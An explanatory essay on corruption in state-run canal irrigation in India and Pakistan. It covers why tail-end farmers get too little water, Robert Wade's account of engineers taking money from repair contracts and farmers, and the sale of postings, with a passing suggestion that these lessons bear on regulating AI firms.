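# Corruption in state-run canal irrigation, the farmers at the end of the canal, and what the record suggests about regulating AI firms

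## How does a large state canal work, and why does the tail run short?

Canal irrigation carries water from a river or reservoir to farmland through a network of open channels. In South Asia, governments own and run most of the large networks, many of which date from British rule. On many of these canals, the water runs out before everyone has had a turn. Farmers near the start of a canal, called head-enders, take more than their share, and farmers near the far end, called tail-enders, get what is left. Robert Wade, a political economist who did fieldwork in South India between 1976 and 1982, traced part of the shortage to corruption: engineers sold water and repair contracts, and politicians sold the engineers their postings. Other researchers have since measured flows, modelled the bargaining between farmers and officials, and studied attempts at reform in India and Pakistan. Their findings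 may also bear on outside regulators of leading AI companies, who must enforce rules on well-placed parties on behalf of people with much less leverage.

### From reservoir to field

A main canal carries water from a reservoir, or from a barrage across a river, to secondary canals called distributaries. Each distributary serves many outlets, which are openings that each release water to one group of farmers. A field channel then carries the water from the outlet to individual plots. Very large systems add branch canals above the distributaries and smaller channels, called minors, below them. The land that a canal or outlet is meant to irrigate is its command area, which South Indian officials call the ayacut.

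*Secure Rights and Non-Credibility* (Mollinga, 2016) describes three levels of the Tungabhadra Left Bank Canal in Karnataka, in southern India, each controlled differently. Engineers from the Irrigation Department, the state agency that builds and runs the canals, control the main canal, which is more than 200 kilometres long and feeds over 80 secondary canals. Farmers influence this level mostly by lobbying and protest. On the secondary canals, the department's staff are supposed to operate every outlet by themselves. In practice, the richer farmers negotiate a timetable with the engineers, who print it on pamphlets, and in the dry weeks groups of farmers hire men to guard the gates at night. Below each outlet, the department has no formal role. A few dozen farmers with 20 to 60 hectares between them take turns using the water over a seven-day week, and the length of each turn is proportional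 to the size of the plot. In a unit of 42 hectares, a one-hectare plot gets the full flow for four hours a week.

So every level of the canal system has a tail. A distributary can be at the tail of the main canal, an outlet at the tail of that distributary, and a farmer at the tail of the field channel. Some farmers' land is at the tail of all three.

The lowest-ranking canal workers, the patrollers, walk or ride the channels and move the gates. Wade's *Trust as a Factor in Canal Performance* pointed out that Indian departments recruit such field staff from among landless labourers, who command little respect in the villages. Above them are Junior Engineers and Assistant Engineers, then an Executive Engineer in charge of a division, a Superintending Engineer in charge of a circle of divisions, and a Chief Engineer. The top titles vary by state. In Bihar, in eastern India, Chief Engineers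 run zones and answer to Engineers-in-Chief and a senior civil servant, according to *Outcomes of Surface Irrigation Projects in Bihar* (2022), a report by the national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India. The report also found that across four Bihar projects the department lacked 46 to 76 percent of its Junior Engineers and 60 to 83 percent of its Assistant Engineers.

Few of these engineers specialize in operation and maintenance, which means running the gates, sharing out the water and keeping the channels in repair. Wade observed that the department's main business has been construction, so most engineers spend most of their careers building things and make their reputations that way. They typically left a post within 15 to 20 months. The department's budget came from the state government and did not depend on the water fees that farmers paid, so the department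 lost no money when the tail ran dry.

### Gates and fixed openings

On southern canals such as the Tungabhadra, an outlet is a pipe with a steel gate. The state drew up an unusually detailed plan that prescribed which crop a farmer could grow on each plot, in which season and with how much water, and published the list in its official gazette. Engineers still calculate releases from that list. The flow due to each outlet changes with the season and the supply, so somebody has to keep adjusting the gates and, in doing so, decides who gets water that day. A patroller who leaves a gate open for three extra hours favours one group at the expense of another, and can have it back in place by morning, with nothing left to inspect.

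*Protective Irrigation in India and Pakistan* (Jurriens, Mollinga and Wester, 1996) explains that engineers in northwest India and what is now Pakistan, by contrast, wanted cheap canals with few control structures and "automatic" distribution. In Pakistan's Punjab province, where some 58,000 outlets draw on 37,000 kilometres of canal, the outlets have no gates. The width of the opening fixes each outlet's share of the water, and the department makes it wider for outlets that serve more land (Jacoby and Mansuri, 2017, *Misgoverning the Commons*). Staff still operate gates where distributaries leave the main canal, and they send water down the distributaries in rotation. But once a distributary is running, a patroller has nothing to adjust at the outlets.

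This removes most of the daily discretion, but farmers can still cheat. They can break the masonry and widen the opening, and field measurements in Pakistan later found many widened outlets. They can also siphon water over the bank or cut through it. The official's remaining power is to decide whether to notice, repair and prosecute. Fixed openings also make widening easier to detect, because a widened outlet draws extra water day and night but stays that way until someone rebuilds it, so an inspector with a tape measure can find it at any time.

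### How a modest excess empties the tail

Each canal and outlet has an authorised discharge, the flow it is officially entitled to. In Punjab the department sets this in proportion to the cultivable land served. The delivery performance ratio is the actual flow over a season divided by the authorised discharge, so an outlet with a ratio of 0.5 got half the water it was due. Engineers also use the ratio to check Indian canals. Sunil and Mirajkar applied it to the Mula command area in Maharashtra and compared the results with satellite images of the vegetation.

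Suppose 100 units of water enter a distributary with ten equal outlets, each entitled to 10. The first five outlets take 14 each, or 70 in total, which leaves 30. Outlets 6, 7 and 8 take their 10 each, and outlets 9 and 10 get nothing. The ratio of water received to entitlement is therefore 1.4 for the first five outlets, 1.0 for the next three and zero for the last two.

In general, if the shortage falls entirely on the end of the canal, the number of outlets that go dry equals the total excess taken upstream (here five times 4, or 20 units) divided by one outlet's entitlement. No upstream outlet has taken an outrageous amount, and three outlets in the lower half still get their full share. If all ten outlets try to take 14 units, the first seven succeed, the eighth gets 2, and the last two again get nothing. Real canals have leaks, rotations and the occasional trickle at the end, but the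 shortage still falls disproportionately on the outlets there.

In the example, the ratio is exactly 1.0 both on average across the ten outlets and at the head of the distributary, so a supervisor who checks only whether the distributary received its water will find nothing wrong. The total harvest also falls. Jacoby and Mansuri assume, as most economists would, that each extra unit of water adds less to a crop than the one before, so the last 4 units at outlet 1 produce less than the first 4 would have produced at outlet 10.

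Head-enders want 14 partly because the designers never meant 10 to be enough. Most large canals in India and Pakistan follow a principle called protective irrigation, which Jurriens and colleagues sum up as "scarcity by design". Colonial engineers, with famine in mind, spread the water thinly so that as many farmers as possible could save a crop in a bad year. The ration covers only part of what a full crop on all of a farmer's land would need. The plan makes sense for a region, but it frustrates individual farmers, who can always use more water. Mollinga estimates that on the Tungabhadra canal, two seasons of rice use four to five times as much water as the single light crop the plan prescribes, so one hectare of double-cropped rice near the head uses up the ration of four or five hectares.

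The state encouraged the habit there. The reservoir was ready in 1953, but the canals were not finished until 1968. For those fifteen years water was plentiful and the canals reached little land. India was short of food, and the government wanted rice. Head-enders were growing rice before many tail-enders had a canal.

Livelihoods can differ sharply between the head and tail of a canal. The Wire's *Why Farmers' Control on Canal Water Is Key to Solving Agrarian Distress* compared two farmers on another Karnataka canal, the Narayanpur Right Bank Canal. Veeranna, near the source, grows rice and can fall back on a government minimum price. Sabanna, at the far end, depends on the monsoon and struggles to water even dry-land crops.

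### Measured shortages in India

Figures on how much water each farmer gets are hard to find. Das and Dutta (2023), in *Decentralization and Spatial (Mis-)Allocation of Irrigation Water*, found that officials in the state of Orissa do not meter the flow in their canals. The government research institute ICAR-IIWM, in a bulletin connected with a workshop it held in February 2024, still listed the lack of measuring devices among the main constraints on Indian canals. Das and Dutta therefore surveyed farmers in 2019, asking how many of the season's water releases, each lasting about a week, had reached them that year and ten years earlier. Under central management, farmers further from the canal got fewer releases. But memory over ten years is unreliable, and distance from the canal is not quite the same as position along it.

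The best measurements come from the left main canal of Nagarjuna Sagar, a very large reservoir on the Krishna river in southern India. For *Water Scarcity Effects on Equitable Water Distribution and Land Use* (2008), Gaur, Biggs and colleagues combined flow records from 107 of the canal's 111 major offtakes with crop statistics and satellite images from a wet year, a normal year and a year of severe drought. In the wet year, the canal delivered enough water to cover the irrigated land to a depth of 1.23 metres in the head zone, 0.33 in the middle and 0.17 at the tail.

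Those depths exaggerate the unfairness. The planners gave the tail zone water only for light crops after the monsoon, so its official allocation works out at about a quarter of the head zone's per hectare. Dividing deliveries by allocations is a fairer test, and the volumes that Gaur and colleagues report give these delivery performance ratios:

| Period | Head zone | Middle zone | Tail zone |
|---|---|---|---|
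| Average, 1995–2000 | 1.11 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 2000–01 (wet) | 1.24 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 2001–02 (normal) | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 2002–03 (drought) | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

The records cover only about three quarters of the head zone's irrigated land, so its true ratios were probably higher. Even so, the head did best in every period except the drought. The middle zone did slightly worse than the tail in the wet year, so the decline from head to tail is not always smooth.

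In the wet year 5,142 million cubic metres entered the main canal, nearly 40 percent more than its formal allocation, and the tail zone received 197 million. In the drought the inflow fell to 982 million, about a fifth as much, yet the tail zone received 198 million. Gaur and colleagues credit the department, which closed many of the upstream offtakes and pushed water down to the tail under pressure from the farmers there. Distance and leakage therefore cannot explain why the tail got so little when water was abundant. The wet-year shortage was largely due to how people ran the canal, though this is far from proof of corruption, since lax operation and extensive rice growing would produce the same figures.

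### Causes that need no corruption

Some water always soaks into the bed of an earthen canal. At Nagarjuna Sagar, a third or more of the water that entered the main canal in the wet and normal years was missing from the records of the offtakes and pumping schemes, compared with 17 percent in the drought. That gap includes unrecorded withdrawals as well as seepage, and nobody has separated the two. Designers can allow for seepage in advance, and in Punjab they did so by making outlets wider towards the tail. Jacoby and Mansuri judge the effect of seepage too small to matter on the short channels they studied, which had a median length of 9 kilometres. Inside the field channel, nothing corrects for seepage, so the last farmer in the rotation loses a little water even when everyone obeys the rules.

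Low or unsteady inflow does more damage. A canal fills from the top, so when the supply stops and starts, the water may never build up enough to reach the last outlets. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Performance Audit of Saryu Nahar Pariyojana* (2025) describes this problem on the Saryu canal in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. Engineers in five divisions left 69 percent of their canals dry in the monsoon season of 2017–18 and 79 percent in the following winter. By 2021–22 those shares had fallen to 10 and 26 percent. State officials replied that releases had since come close to matching demand, but the auditors cited 52 days in early 2023 when they clearly had not.

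Unfinished construction made the Saryu shortage worse. Gaps in eight partly built canals cut off 29 of their 72 kilometres from water. One section with a command area of 218,000 hectares still had no outlets by March 2022, so farmers pumped water out of the main canal with their own equipment. Across the whole project, monsoon irrigation reached 22 percent of the target area in 2017–18 and 52 percent in 2021–22.

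Planners can also promise more water than a river can supply. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Accelerated Irrigation Benefits Programme* (2018), a national audit, criticised project reports for inaccurate estimates of both the available water and the land it could serve. If a canal is meant to serve 100,000 hectares but has water for only 60,000, some farmers will go without even if the staff are honest, and which farmers do will depend on where their land lies.

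Decay also reduces the water a canal can deliver. On the Eastern Gandak canal in Bihar, auditors and officials jointly inspected 216 outlets and found 49 percent of them working. Between 2015 and 2021 the average flow was 56 percent of what the canal was built to carry, because of silt, broken structures and bushes growing in the bed. The canal's divisions received only 15 to 22 percent of the money that norms allow for operation and maintenance. Much of the shortfall did not show up in official statistics. Counting each season's crop separately, the department reported irrigating 2.8 million hectares over the six years, but the Comptroller and Auditor General of India calculated that the water entering the canal could have irrigated at most 1.2 million.

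Canals can also run short because farmers distrust officials and one another. Wade called this a "syndrome of anarchy", a phrase he borrowed from Henry Hart, an earlier student of Indian canals. A farmer who doubts that water will arrive on time takes it out of turn. An engineer who expects farmers to break the gates sees little point in working hard to keep to the schedule. Each side's conduct then confirms what the other expected. Wade thought that many farmers would hold back if they were confident that others would too. Mollinga objects to the word anarchy, because he found rules everywhere on the Tungabhadra canal. The engineers there even keep an unofficial version of the table that sets water levels along the main canal, because they found the official one hopelessly unrealistic. The two accounts are compatible, because farmers and engineers do follow rules, but they worked those rules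 out under pressure and on terms that favored the stronger farmers.

### Silt, and who gains from it

When silt builds up in a distributary, it shifts water from the tail to the head, even if nobody touches a gate or widens an outlet. The sediment raises the water level near the head, so the outlets there draw more, and lowers it near the tail, so the outlets there draw less. In Punjab, the Irrigation Department does most of its dredging during an annual closure in January, and its engineers decide which channels to clean and how thoroughly. Tail-enders therefore have reason to lobby for dredging, and head-enders have reason to lobby against it. For this reason, Jacoby and Mansuri treat the suppression of maintenance as a form of water theft.

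Corruption is hard to identify because honest neglect leaves the same traces. In Maharashtra, in western India, auditors photographed poorly kept canals on two projects, Andhali and Wagholibuti, and concluded that bad maintenance had kept water from the tail. The state government replied that Andhali's dam had held too little water to make maintenance worthwhile and that workers cleaned the Wagholibuti canals every year. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Performance Audit on Outcomes in Surface Irrigation* (2021) rejected the reply, citing the photographs and a survey of farmers. The Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra*, a news report on the audit, adds that none of the 66 farmers surveyed in 12 villages on these two projects and a third project had received canal water.

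The auditors were probably right about the state of the canals, but a photograph of a choked channel doesn't show why it is choked. In Bihar, where divisions got about a fifth of the maintenance money they needed, even honest engineers would have left a lot of silt in place. Elsewhere the money may have arrived but been stolen, or the engineers may have left the silt because farmers near the head of the canal asked them to.

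## How did engineers in South India make money from water and repairs?

People who work on a canal often know why the silt is still there, which an auditor's photograph cannot show. Wade (1982), in *The system of administrative and political corruption*, used that kind of knowledge to explain how some irrigation engineers in one South Indian state raised large illicit incomes. They took money "from works", through contracts for maintaining the canals, and "from the ayacut", from farmers whose land the canals served. They passed part of it to their superiors and to politicians, who decided where each engineer would work next.

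Huppert (2013), in *Viewpoint*, recalls the study as one of two papers from the 1980s that shocked water specialists by showing how prone public irrigation is to corruption and rent-seeking. Rent-seeking means spending effort or money to win income from something scarce instead of producing more of it. Huppert (2006), in *Water Management in the 'Moral Hazard Trap'*, quotes Robert Repetto, who thought in 1986 that canal networks were working as designed, if one took the design to be a system for rent-seeking. Repetto observed that engineers think of a network as a hydraulic design and blame bad management when it falls short of that design.

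### How Wade could know

Wade did not name the state in his article, but it was probably Andhra Pradesh, because his later book, *Village Republics*, draws on research in dry areas there. The state's Irrigation Department ran nearly all the canals. Farmers who used them grew mostly rice, followed by groundnut, hybrid sorghum and cotton.

Bribes leave few documents, so Wade relied on what he saw and on what people on and around the canals told him. Customary payments are easier to learn about this way than one-off ones. If contractors always owe the same percentage, then contractors, clerks and junior officers all have to know the figure, and an outsider who stays long enough may hear it from several of them. James (2010), in *Challenging the 'Percentage System'*, similarly distinguishes ad hoc bribes in India from institutionalised ones, which move up organised chains of officials and politicians.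 James thinks the institutionalised kind costs the treasury far more, but concedes that few reliable estimates exist.

Such testimony can show that a practice exists, who takes part and how it works, but it is much less reliable on amounts. A farmer who has lost a crop has reason to blame the engineer, and an engineer in a poor posting has reason to exaggerate what colleagues elsewhere make. Testimony also cannot show how much of the water shortage at a canal's tail is due to corruption rather than seepage or a weak monsoon. Wade was fairly open about these limits. He reported some figures as what local people said, and he called his main judgement about bribes and the tail a "strong impression".

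Researchers occasionally obtain better records of bribery. Shahid (2018), in a doctoral thesis on drinking-water projects in Pakistan's Punjab province, got the bribe accounts that 28 construction contractors had kept for their own use and compared them with an independent expert's assessment of 20 finished projects. The size of the bribes depended heavily on whether firms had competed for the contract or the engineer in charge had in effect chosen the winner. Nobody has produced comparable records for the canals Wade studied.

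Wade looked for the same practices elsewhere. An enquiry in a second southern state pointed to a similar trade in irrigation posts, and he found two other accounts that gave figures for the contract money. Those accounts also rest largely on testimony, but from different people in different places, who had no reason to coordinate their stories with his informants.

### Money from works

Each year the department hires private contractors to dig out silt and to mend banks, gates and linings. A contractor does the job and submits a bill. Before the government pays, engineers have to accept the work and office staff have to process the paperwork. Because any of them can delay the payment, each can ask for a share of it.

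The Santhanam Committee, which the Government of India set up to find ways of preventing corruption, heard about such shares from many witnesses. Its 1964 report described how the officials concerned took a regular percentage of all government contracts and divided it "in agreed proportions". Contractors who refused to pay could expect difficulty and delay in getting their money. The usual figure for Public Works Department construction was 7 to 11 percent. Wade thought this figure relevant to canals because the states' Irrigation Departments are offshoots of that department.

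A much larger figure comes from the Kosi canals in Bihar, which a researcher named Pant studied in 1979. Contractors there normally gave about 30 percent of the bill to Supervisors (junior engineering staff) and the officers above them, and another 10 percent to office staff. The contractors kept 10 to 20 percent as profit, which left only 40 to 50 percent for the work itself.

On a bill of 100,000 rupees, 40,000 went to officials and 40,000 to 50,000 was spent on the canal. An honest contractor taking the same profit would have spent 80,000 to 90,000 on it. So farmers got a little over half of the repairs the government had paid for. At the rates the Santhanam Committee heard about, they would have got roughly nine tenths.

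The two figures differ partly because the committee was reporting on public works across the country, while Pant was reporting on one canal system fifteen years later. Maintenance may also be easier to fake than construction. A missing bridge is obvious, but once the water is back in the canal, nobody can easily see whether the contractor dug out a metre of silt or half a metre. Anyone who suspects the contractor dug too little needs confirmation from the engineer, who has already taken a cut.

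Contractors have little reason to complain about the engineer's cut if they can cover it by skimping on the work, without losing profit. The government pays the full price and receives a certificate that the work was done. The farmers who depend on the channel bear the loss, and they are not party to the contract.

More recent accounts suggest that such percentages can change with the government. A contractor in Maharashtra told the newspaper DNA, for its column *Maharashtra's Watergate*, that under a coalition of the Shiv Sena and the BJP, the irrigation minister took 5 percent of a project's cost and officials got modest fixed sums. Under the next coalition, of the Congress and the NCP, the rate rose to 10 percent, with 7 percent going to the minister and 1 percent each to the executive engineer, the chief engineer and others. This is one contractor's account, and it concerns large new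 projects more than routine repairs.

In Indonesia, corruption is tied even more closely to the paperwork. Suhardiman and Mollinga (2016), in *Institutionalised corruption in Indonesian irrigation*, describe a custom of payments called *upeti* that became established under Suharto's New Order government and outlived it. They concluded from 100 interviews with people who worked in the water sector that the rules of corruption had become part of the procedures for managing projects, and that people in the agency regarded the payments as normal.

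### Money from the ayacut

The second stream of income came from farmers, who paid the staff to get water, either individually or as villages. Wade describes these payments as variable levies, unlike the customary percentages that contractors paid. The amount staff could charge depended on how badly farmers needed water that week and how much they feared losing it.

The layout of the canals gave the staff power over the farmers. A summary of one group of canal villages in the SES Library, a database of case studies on shared natural resources, describes a single large reservoir at the head and control gates outside the village boundaries. Below the gates, the villages organised and paid for their own affairs. They employed field guards, and "common irrigators" who divided the water among the fields. But they had no control over the gates themselves, and villages at the tail end of the canal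 paid officials to make sure that water reached them.

An engineer who wanted more money from the ayacut could cut off water to a vulnerable area until the farmers paid. Often he only had to threaten to do so, or let it be known that the reservoir was low. Wade points out that areas near the head of the canal could be vulnerable too, because a gate that can flood an upstream village's fields can also cut off their water.

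Farmers came to put little trust in the announced dates for opening and closing the canal, or in what officials told them about the amount of water available. Before the second irrigation season of the year, the Executive Engineer might warn that water would be short, and farmers were liable to take this as a signal to start offering bribes. That made it hard to give an honest warning. If the reservoir really was low and farmers assumed the engineer wanted money, some of them would pay and plant rice anyway, and the shortage would be worse than if they had believed the warning and switched to a crop that needed less water.

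Farmers could rarely prove that an engineer was lying, because water supplies really do fluctuate. Huppert analyses this as a problem of "hidden information", which in economics arises when an agent (someone relied on to do a job) learns something about outside conditions that the principal (the person relying on them) cannot observe. Here the farmer is the principal and the official at the gate is the agent. The official knows how much water is coming down the canal, but the farmer sees only a dry outlet. The cause could be the weather, a decision higher up or the official's own choice, and the official can always blame the weather.

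Officials at each level of the department can likewise use what they know against those below them. The patroller at the bottom may not know how much water the division will get next week, because often only the most senior engineers know how much is in the reservoir and how they plan to divide it.

Village revenue collectors, like engineers, profited from records that farmers could not see. On the Sriramsagar canals in Andhra Pradesh in the 1990s, they gathered the official water fees, which depended on the crop and the area irrigated. Farmers had no access to the accounts and the Revenue Department could not check the fields, so, according to Huppert, collectors could hand over much less than they had taken in. A farmer could therefore pay the official fee, have the collector keep part of it, and still have to pay someone else for the water.

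### What a rumour is worth

Uncertainty was so profitable for engineers because it raised the amount farmers would pay to guarantee their water. Suppose a farmer's rice will fetch 1,000 rupees if the last waterings arrive and 200 if they do not, so that missing them costs 800. If the farmer is 95 percent sure of getting the water without paying anyone, the expected loss is 5 percent of 800, and a guarantee is worth at most 40 rupees. Now suppose the reservoir's level has not changed, but a rumour that it is low cuts the farmer's confidence to 60 percent. The expected loss rises to 40 percent of 800, so the farmer will now pay up to 320 rupees, eight times as much.

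More generally, let *L* be the loss from a failed watering, *p* the chance of getting water without paying a bribe and *q* the chance of getting it after paying. A farmer who weighs only the average outcome should pay at most (*q* − *p*) × *L*. On a canal that delivers to everybody on schedule, *p* and *q* are equal, so a bribe is worth nothing. Staff can make a bribe worth more by getting water to farmers who have paid, which raises *q*, or by making the supply worse, or seem worse, for everyone else, which lowers *p*.

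Raising *q* is hard work, especially at the tail, because someone has to patrol the canal, perhaps at night, and stop dozens of upstream villages from taking more than their share. Lowering *p* is easier, since an engineer can do it by closing a gate or spreading rumors. An engineer interested mainly in income will usually prefer to lower *p*, and would lose money if the canal ran on time.

### Paying for extra water and paying for water already due

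People use the word bribe for two different transactions. In one, the official sells what belongs to someone else. A farmer near the head of the canal, whose outlet has a right to 10 units, pays the patroller to let it take 14, and both gain at the expense of farmers further down. The other is extortion, even if the farmer brings the money, because the official charges for what the farmer should have had for nothing. A farmer at the tail end with a right to 10 units expects to get 2, and pays to get the full 10.

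Huppert sees the second transaction as the core problem of large public canals. In this account, staff keep deliveries unpredictable and then collect side-payments for a service that is already part of their job. The first kind of deal also creates demand for the second. Once the patroller has sold 4 extra units to each of several outlets near the head, there is a real shortage at the tail, and farmers there must pay the staff to get some of the water back.

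In practice, it is often hard to tell a payment for extra water from a payment for water the farmer should have been entitled to anyway. Entitlements on southern canals depended on the official crop list, and Wade observed that its zoning often made no ecological sense. On paper, a farmer who paid for water to grow rice on land listed for groundnut was buying extra water. But if the land suited rice, the farmer may have seen the payment as a toll for getting round a bad rule. Wade therefore thought it would be a mistake simply to abolish the bribes and enforce the zoning to the letter.

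### How the tail lost water

Corruption did its most direct damage by taking money from maintenance. If half of the repair money never reaches the canal, silt stays in place and keeps shifting water from the tail to the head. Huppert reports that the Sriramsagar canals had received little or no maintenance before a reform in 1997, and that farmers there achieved exceptionally large effects just by clearing blockages. He does not say what happened to the earlier money, so his account is better evidence that neglect left land dry than that corruption caused the neglect.

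Enforcement also suffered. Stopping farmers near the head of the canal from taking too much water is unpleasant work, and a patroller they have paid has reason to leave them alone. Farmers further down who don't get enough then steal water, break gates or offer bribes themselves, as Wade later described.

The timing of water matters almost as much as the quantity. Rice that dries out at the wrong moment can lose much of its yield even if plenty of water comes a fortnight later. A farmer who cannot count on the next watering will be reluctant to spend on seed and fertiliser, and will take as much water as possible when it comes. An official who creates this uncertainty to collect 300 rupees may therefore cost farmers much more than that.

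Wade also thought that the Executive Engineer and the Assistant Engineers were too preoccupied with making money, in what he called "a vast financial enterprise", to give much attention to running the canals. They could earn plenty without operating the system well, so they had little interest in canal operation as a serious profession. For the same reason, he expected them to oppose any reform that reduced their control over day-to-day decisions.

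The Irrigation Department showed no interest in involving farmers more systematically in major decisions about operation and maintenance, and it often neglected to tell them when supplies were going to change. In one southern state the government had set up a separate department, at the World Bank's prompting, to improve the performance of existing canals. The Irrigation Department opposed the new department "tooth and nail", even when it worked below the outlets, and fought hardest when it tried to influence the main canals. A newsletter from ODI, a London research institute, summarised a paper by Syed Hashim Ali on the difficulties such a body faced in Andhra Pradesh in 1980–81 as it tried to deliver a reliable flow at every outlet. Ali's account illustrated the social and political pressures on irrigation staff.

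Some of this opposition would have arisen without corruption. Departments rarely welcome a rival, and engineers may honestly have believed that outsiders would mismanage their canals. But a reliable flow at every outlet would also have given farmers no reason to pay bribes.

### Could bribes carry water to the tail?

There is a reasonable argument that bribery did some good. Extra water is worth more to farmers at the dry tail of a canal than to those at its well-watered head, so tail-end farmers should be willing to pay more for it. If the official plan fails to get water to them and a bribe succeeds, corruption has moved water to where it produces more, much as a market would.

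Wade found cases that fit the argument. Some villages and distributaries at the tail would almost certainly have gone dry in a shortage if the staff had not worked much harder than usual to bring water down, which they did because the villages had paid them. Some upstream villages that gave up the water did not seem to lose a corresponding amount of their harvest. Where that was so, the bribe increased total output and made distribution fairer.

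Wade's impression, though, was that this did not happen on a large enough scale to make up for the uncertainty that the staff had an interest in creating. The staff had very easy alternatives, so a tail village's offer would get water moving only if it was worth more to the engineer than taking his percentage on the next repair contract or frightening some nearby farmers into paying. Wade did not measure how often each of these happened, so figures cannot rule out that he underrated the good cases, but the incentives support his impression.

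The comparison with a market also fails in other ways. A seller in a competitive market who holds back supplies loses customers to other sellers, but there is only one canal, and the official who controls it gains from scarcity. Tail-enders may value the water most and still be outbid, because last year's failed crop has left them with no money. When a farmer buys a length of pipe, to use Huppert's example, both sides can see what is changing hands and a court can step in if one of them cheats, but no court will enforce a promise that a patroller made in return for a bribe.

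An open market would not necessarily solve the problem. Economists of the time often traced corruption to officials' control over scarce public goods, and inferred that deregulation and privatisation would remove it. In *Liberalization and Corruption*, Harriss-White (1996) used evidence from South India to argue that such theories cover only an arbitrary part of how corruption works.

Nathaniel Leff made a related defence in 1964, arguing that corruption can increase investment. Businessmen in poor countries with capricious governments might risk building a factory, he thought, if a bribe could make the government more predictable. Wade replied that the canals gave reason to be especially sceptical, since officials there made their money by being unpredictable. The two cases may differ because a businessman who has bribed someone for a licence then holds it, but a farmer needs water again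 next week, and the official can make him doubt the supply again.

Wade did allow that corruption might help explain the government's own investment in irrigation. Irrigation took more than half of the development budget in some Indian states, although a new canal system can take five to ten years or more to show results. Politicians who cared mainly about rewarding their supporters quickly had no obvious reason to wait that long. But irrigation projects provide a steady flow of contracts and payments long before they provide water, and that may be what kept politicians interested. Farmers did not necessarily benefit. The Maharashtra contractor told DNA that everyone involved had an interest in pushing up the cost of projects, and a state can spend a great deal this way without building much more canal.

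Wade's last mitigating point was that if the government ended bribes, officials would press for higher salaries, and the taxes to pay for them would probably make incomes more unequal. That is plausible, but it is hard to see how it could outweigh the lost harvests, since salaries give officials no reason to keep farmers uncertain about their water.

### Making water harder to sell

One way to stop officials profiting from what farmers don't know is to make the water supply easier for farmers to see and predict. Wade proposed building many small reservoirs along a canal, between the dam and the fields, which the department would fill on a fixed schedule announced well in advance. The farmers below each reservoir would do more of the work of sharing out the water, as they already did with the small village reservoirs known in India as tanks. They could see how much water they had and easily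 check a rumour of shortage. The reservoirs would need expensive land, and not every canal runs through suitable country. Wade was wary of plans that would instead give engineers more freedom to vary supplies, unless someone had first worked out how to discipline their use of it.

His other proposal was training. He admitted that this was a familiar but ineffective remedy for bad bureaucracies, but thought it might do some good here because the engineers knew so little about operating canals. The courses would cover agronomy and management as well as engineering, and would try to build professional pride. Later research on urban water supply in South Asia provides some support for this. Davis (2004) drew on interviews and group discussions with more than 1,400 staff, customers and other informants, and found that where corruption had declined, there had been changes in whom the staff answered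 to and how ashamed they would feel about misconduct.

Pay and promotion would have been more powerful tools, but civil service rules tied the Irrigation Department's terms to those of other departments. Superiors and politicians would still have asked for their share from an engineer who left the course determined to stay honest.

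## Why did politicians control where engineers were posted?

State governments in India regularly transfer officials from one post to another, and Wade found that transfers in the Irrigation Department were for sale. An engineer who refused to pass money upward could expect to be moved before long. Wade considered control over transfers central to the whole corrupt system because it let politicians in the state capital raise the money they needed from the bribes that engineers took on the canal.

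Postings were one of the few ways ministers could reward or punish engineers. Civil service rules fixed pay and promotion, and most officials stayed in government until they retired. But an engineer could get rich in some postings and earn only a salary in others.

### Who sold the posts, and who bought them

Wade described the trade more generally in a 1985 paper on "the market for public office". As Suhardiman and Mollinga summarise it, the rules required officials to move within three years, and those who wanted a good posting had to pay for it. Senior officials handled the transfers of junior ones, and the minister handled those of senior ones. Members of the state's Legislative Assembly could intervene at any level, and often did. A senior engineer could therefore pay the minister for one post and charge subordinates for theirs.

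The price of a post depended on how much money the buyer expected to make in it, mostly from contracts and partly from farmers. In his study of the Kosi canals in Bihar, Pant also mentions "huge amounts of money" changing hands when engineers moved to places they preferred, or from design and investigation into units that carried out works. Engineers in design offices don't approve contractors' bills, so they have few opportunities to take bribes.

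Officials had no right to be consulted about a transfer or even to state a preference. The government did not have to give reasons, and officials could not appeal. An official who liked a post might therefore have to pay to keep it. West Bengal's irrigation department also had no prescribed norms for transfers for a time. It drew up lists of engineers who had served their time in an office and submitted the lists to the minister, even for the junior grades.

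The political scientist James Scott distinguished "parochial" corruption, in which officials favour relatives, friends or members of their own caste, from "market" corruption, in which they favour whoever pays most. Suhardiman and Mollinga class the transfers Wade described as market corruption. Engineers without family connections can get posts in such a market, but only if they are willing to take bribes.

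### What a post was worth

Suppose a canal post brings in 100 a year in illicit income, on top of a salary that would be the same anywhere, and the holder can expect to keep it for 18 months. A buyer will then pay at most 150 for the post. If several engineers want it, they will bid the price up towards 150, and nearly all the gain will go to whoever controls the transfer. The engineer collects the money and takes the risk, but may end up little richer than a colleague in the design office. Real engineers probably kept more, because nobody could be sure how much a post would yield.

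An engineer who refuses bribes would earn only the salary from the post, so paying even 50 for it would mean losing 50. A minister could give the post to an honest engineer for free, but would then give up 150, and would give it up again at the next transfer. Honest engineers will therefore tend to end up in posts that nobody wants to buy, away from the gates and the repair contracts, and the canals may have few of them even if the department employs many.

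The sale of posts limits what a government can achieve by punishing individual engineers. If the police arrest an engineer after six months, the minister can sell the vacant post again. The successor then needs to recover the price paid for the post from the same contractors and farmers. Wade stressed the strong pressure on each engineer from superiors, politicians and farmers, who all expected the usual conduct.

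Punishment would have more effect if it were common enough to lower the price of posts. If engineers expect fines and suspensions to cost them an average of 30 over a posting, they will offer only 120 for a post that yields 150, so the seller bears most of the cost of enforcement. That makes selling posts less profitable, but it also gives the minister a reason to obstruct the police. The bribes will continue, because the post is still worth buying at the lower price, even with the expected penalty.

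Paying for their posts also turns engineers against reform. Suppose a new schedule makes water deliveries more reliable and halves a post's illicit income to 50 a year. The next buyer will offer 75 for the post and be no worse off than before. But an engineer who has just paid 150 will collect only 75 over 18 months, and therefore has a strong reason to make the schedule fail.

Short postings made all this worse. Engineers could not be sure of lasting even the usual 15 to 20 months. An engineer who paid 150 and has to leave after ten months will have collected only about 83, so the safest course is to collect as much as possible early. Clearing silt properly takes effort now, but much of the benefit comes in later seasons, when someone else will be in charge. Even an honest engineer has little time to learn how a large canal behaves before moving on.

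### From the canal to the ballot box

Politicians needed the money largely because elections were expensive. In the area Wade studied, people said that nobody should run for the Legislative Assembly without at least one lakh rupees (100,000), except perhaps for a seat reserved for the Scheduled Castes, the groups once called untouchable. In the 1981 local elections, a serious candidate for head of an average-sized village had to expect to spend 30,000 to 50,000 rupees if anyone else was running. An Assembly constituency contains many villages, so a candidate there probably had to spend more than one lakh.

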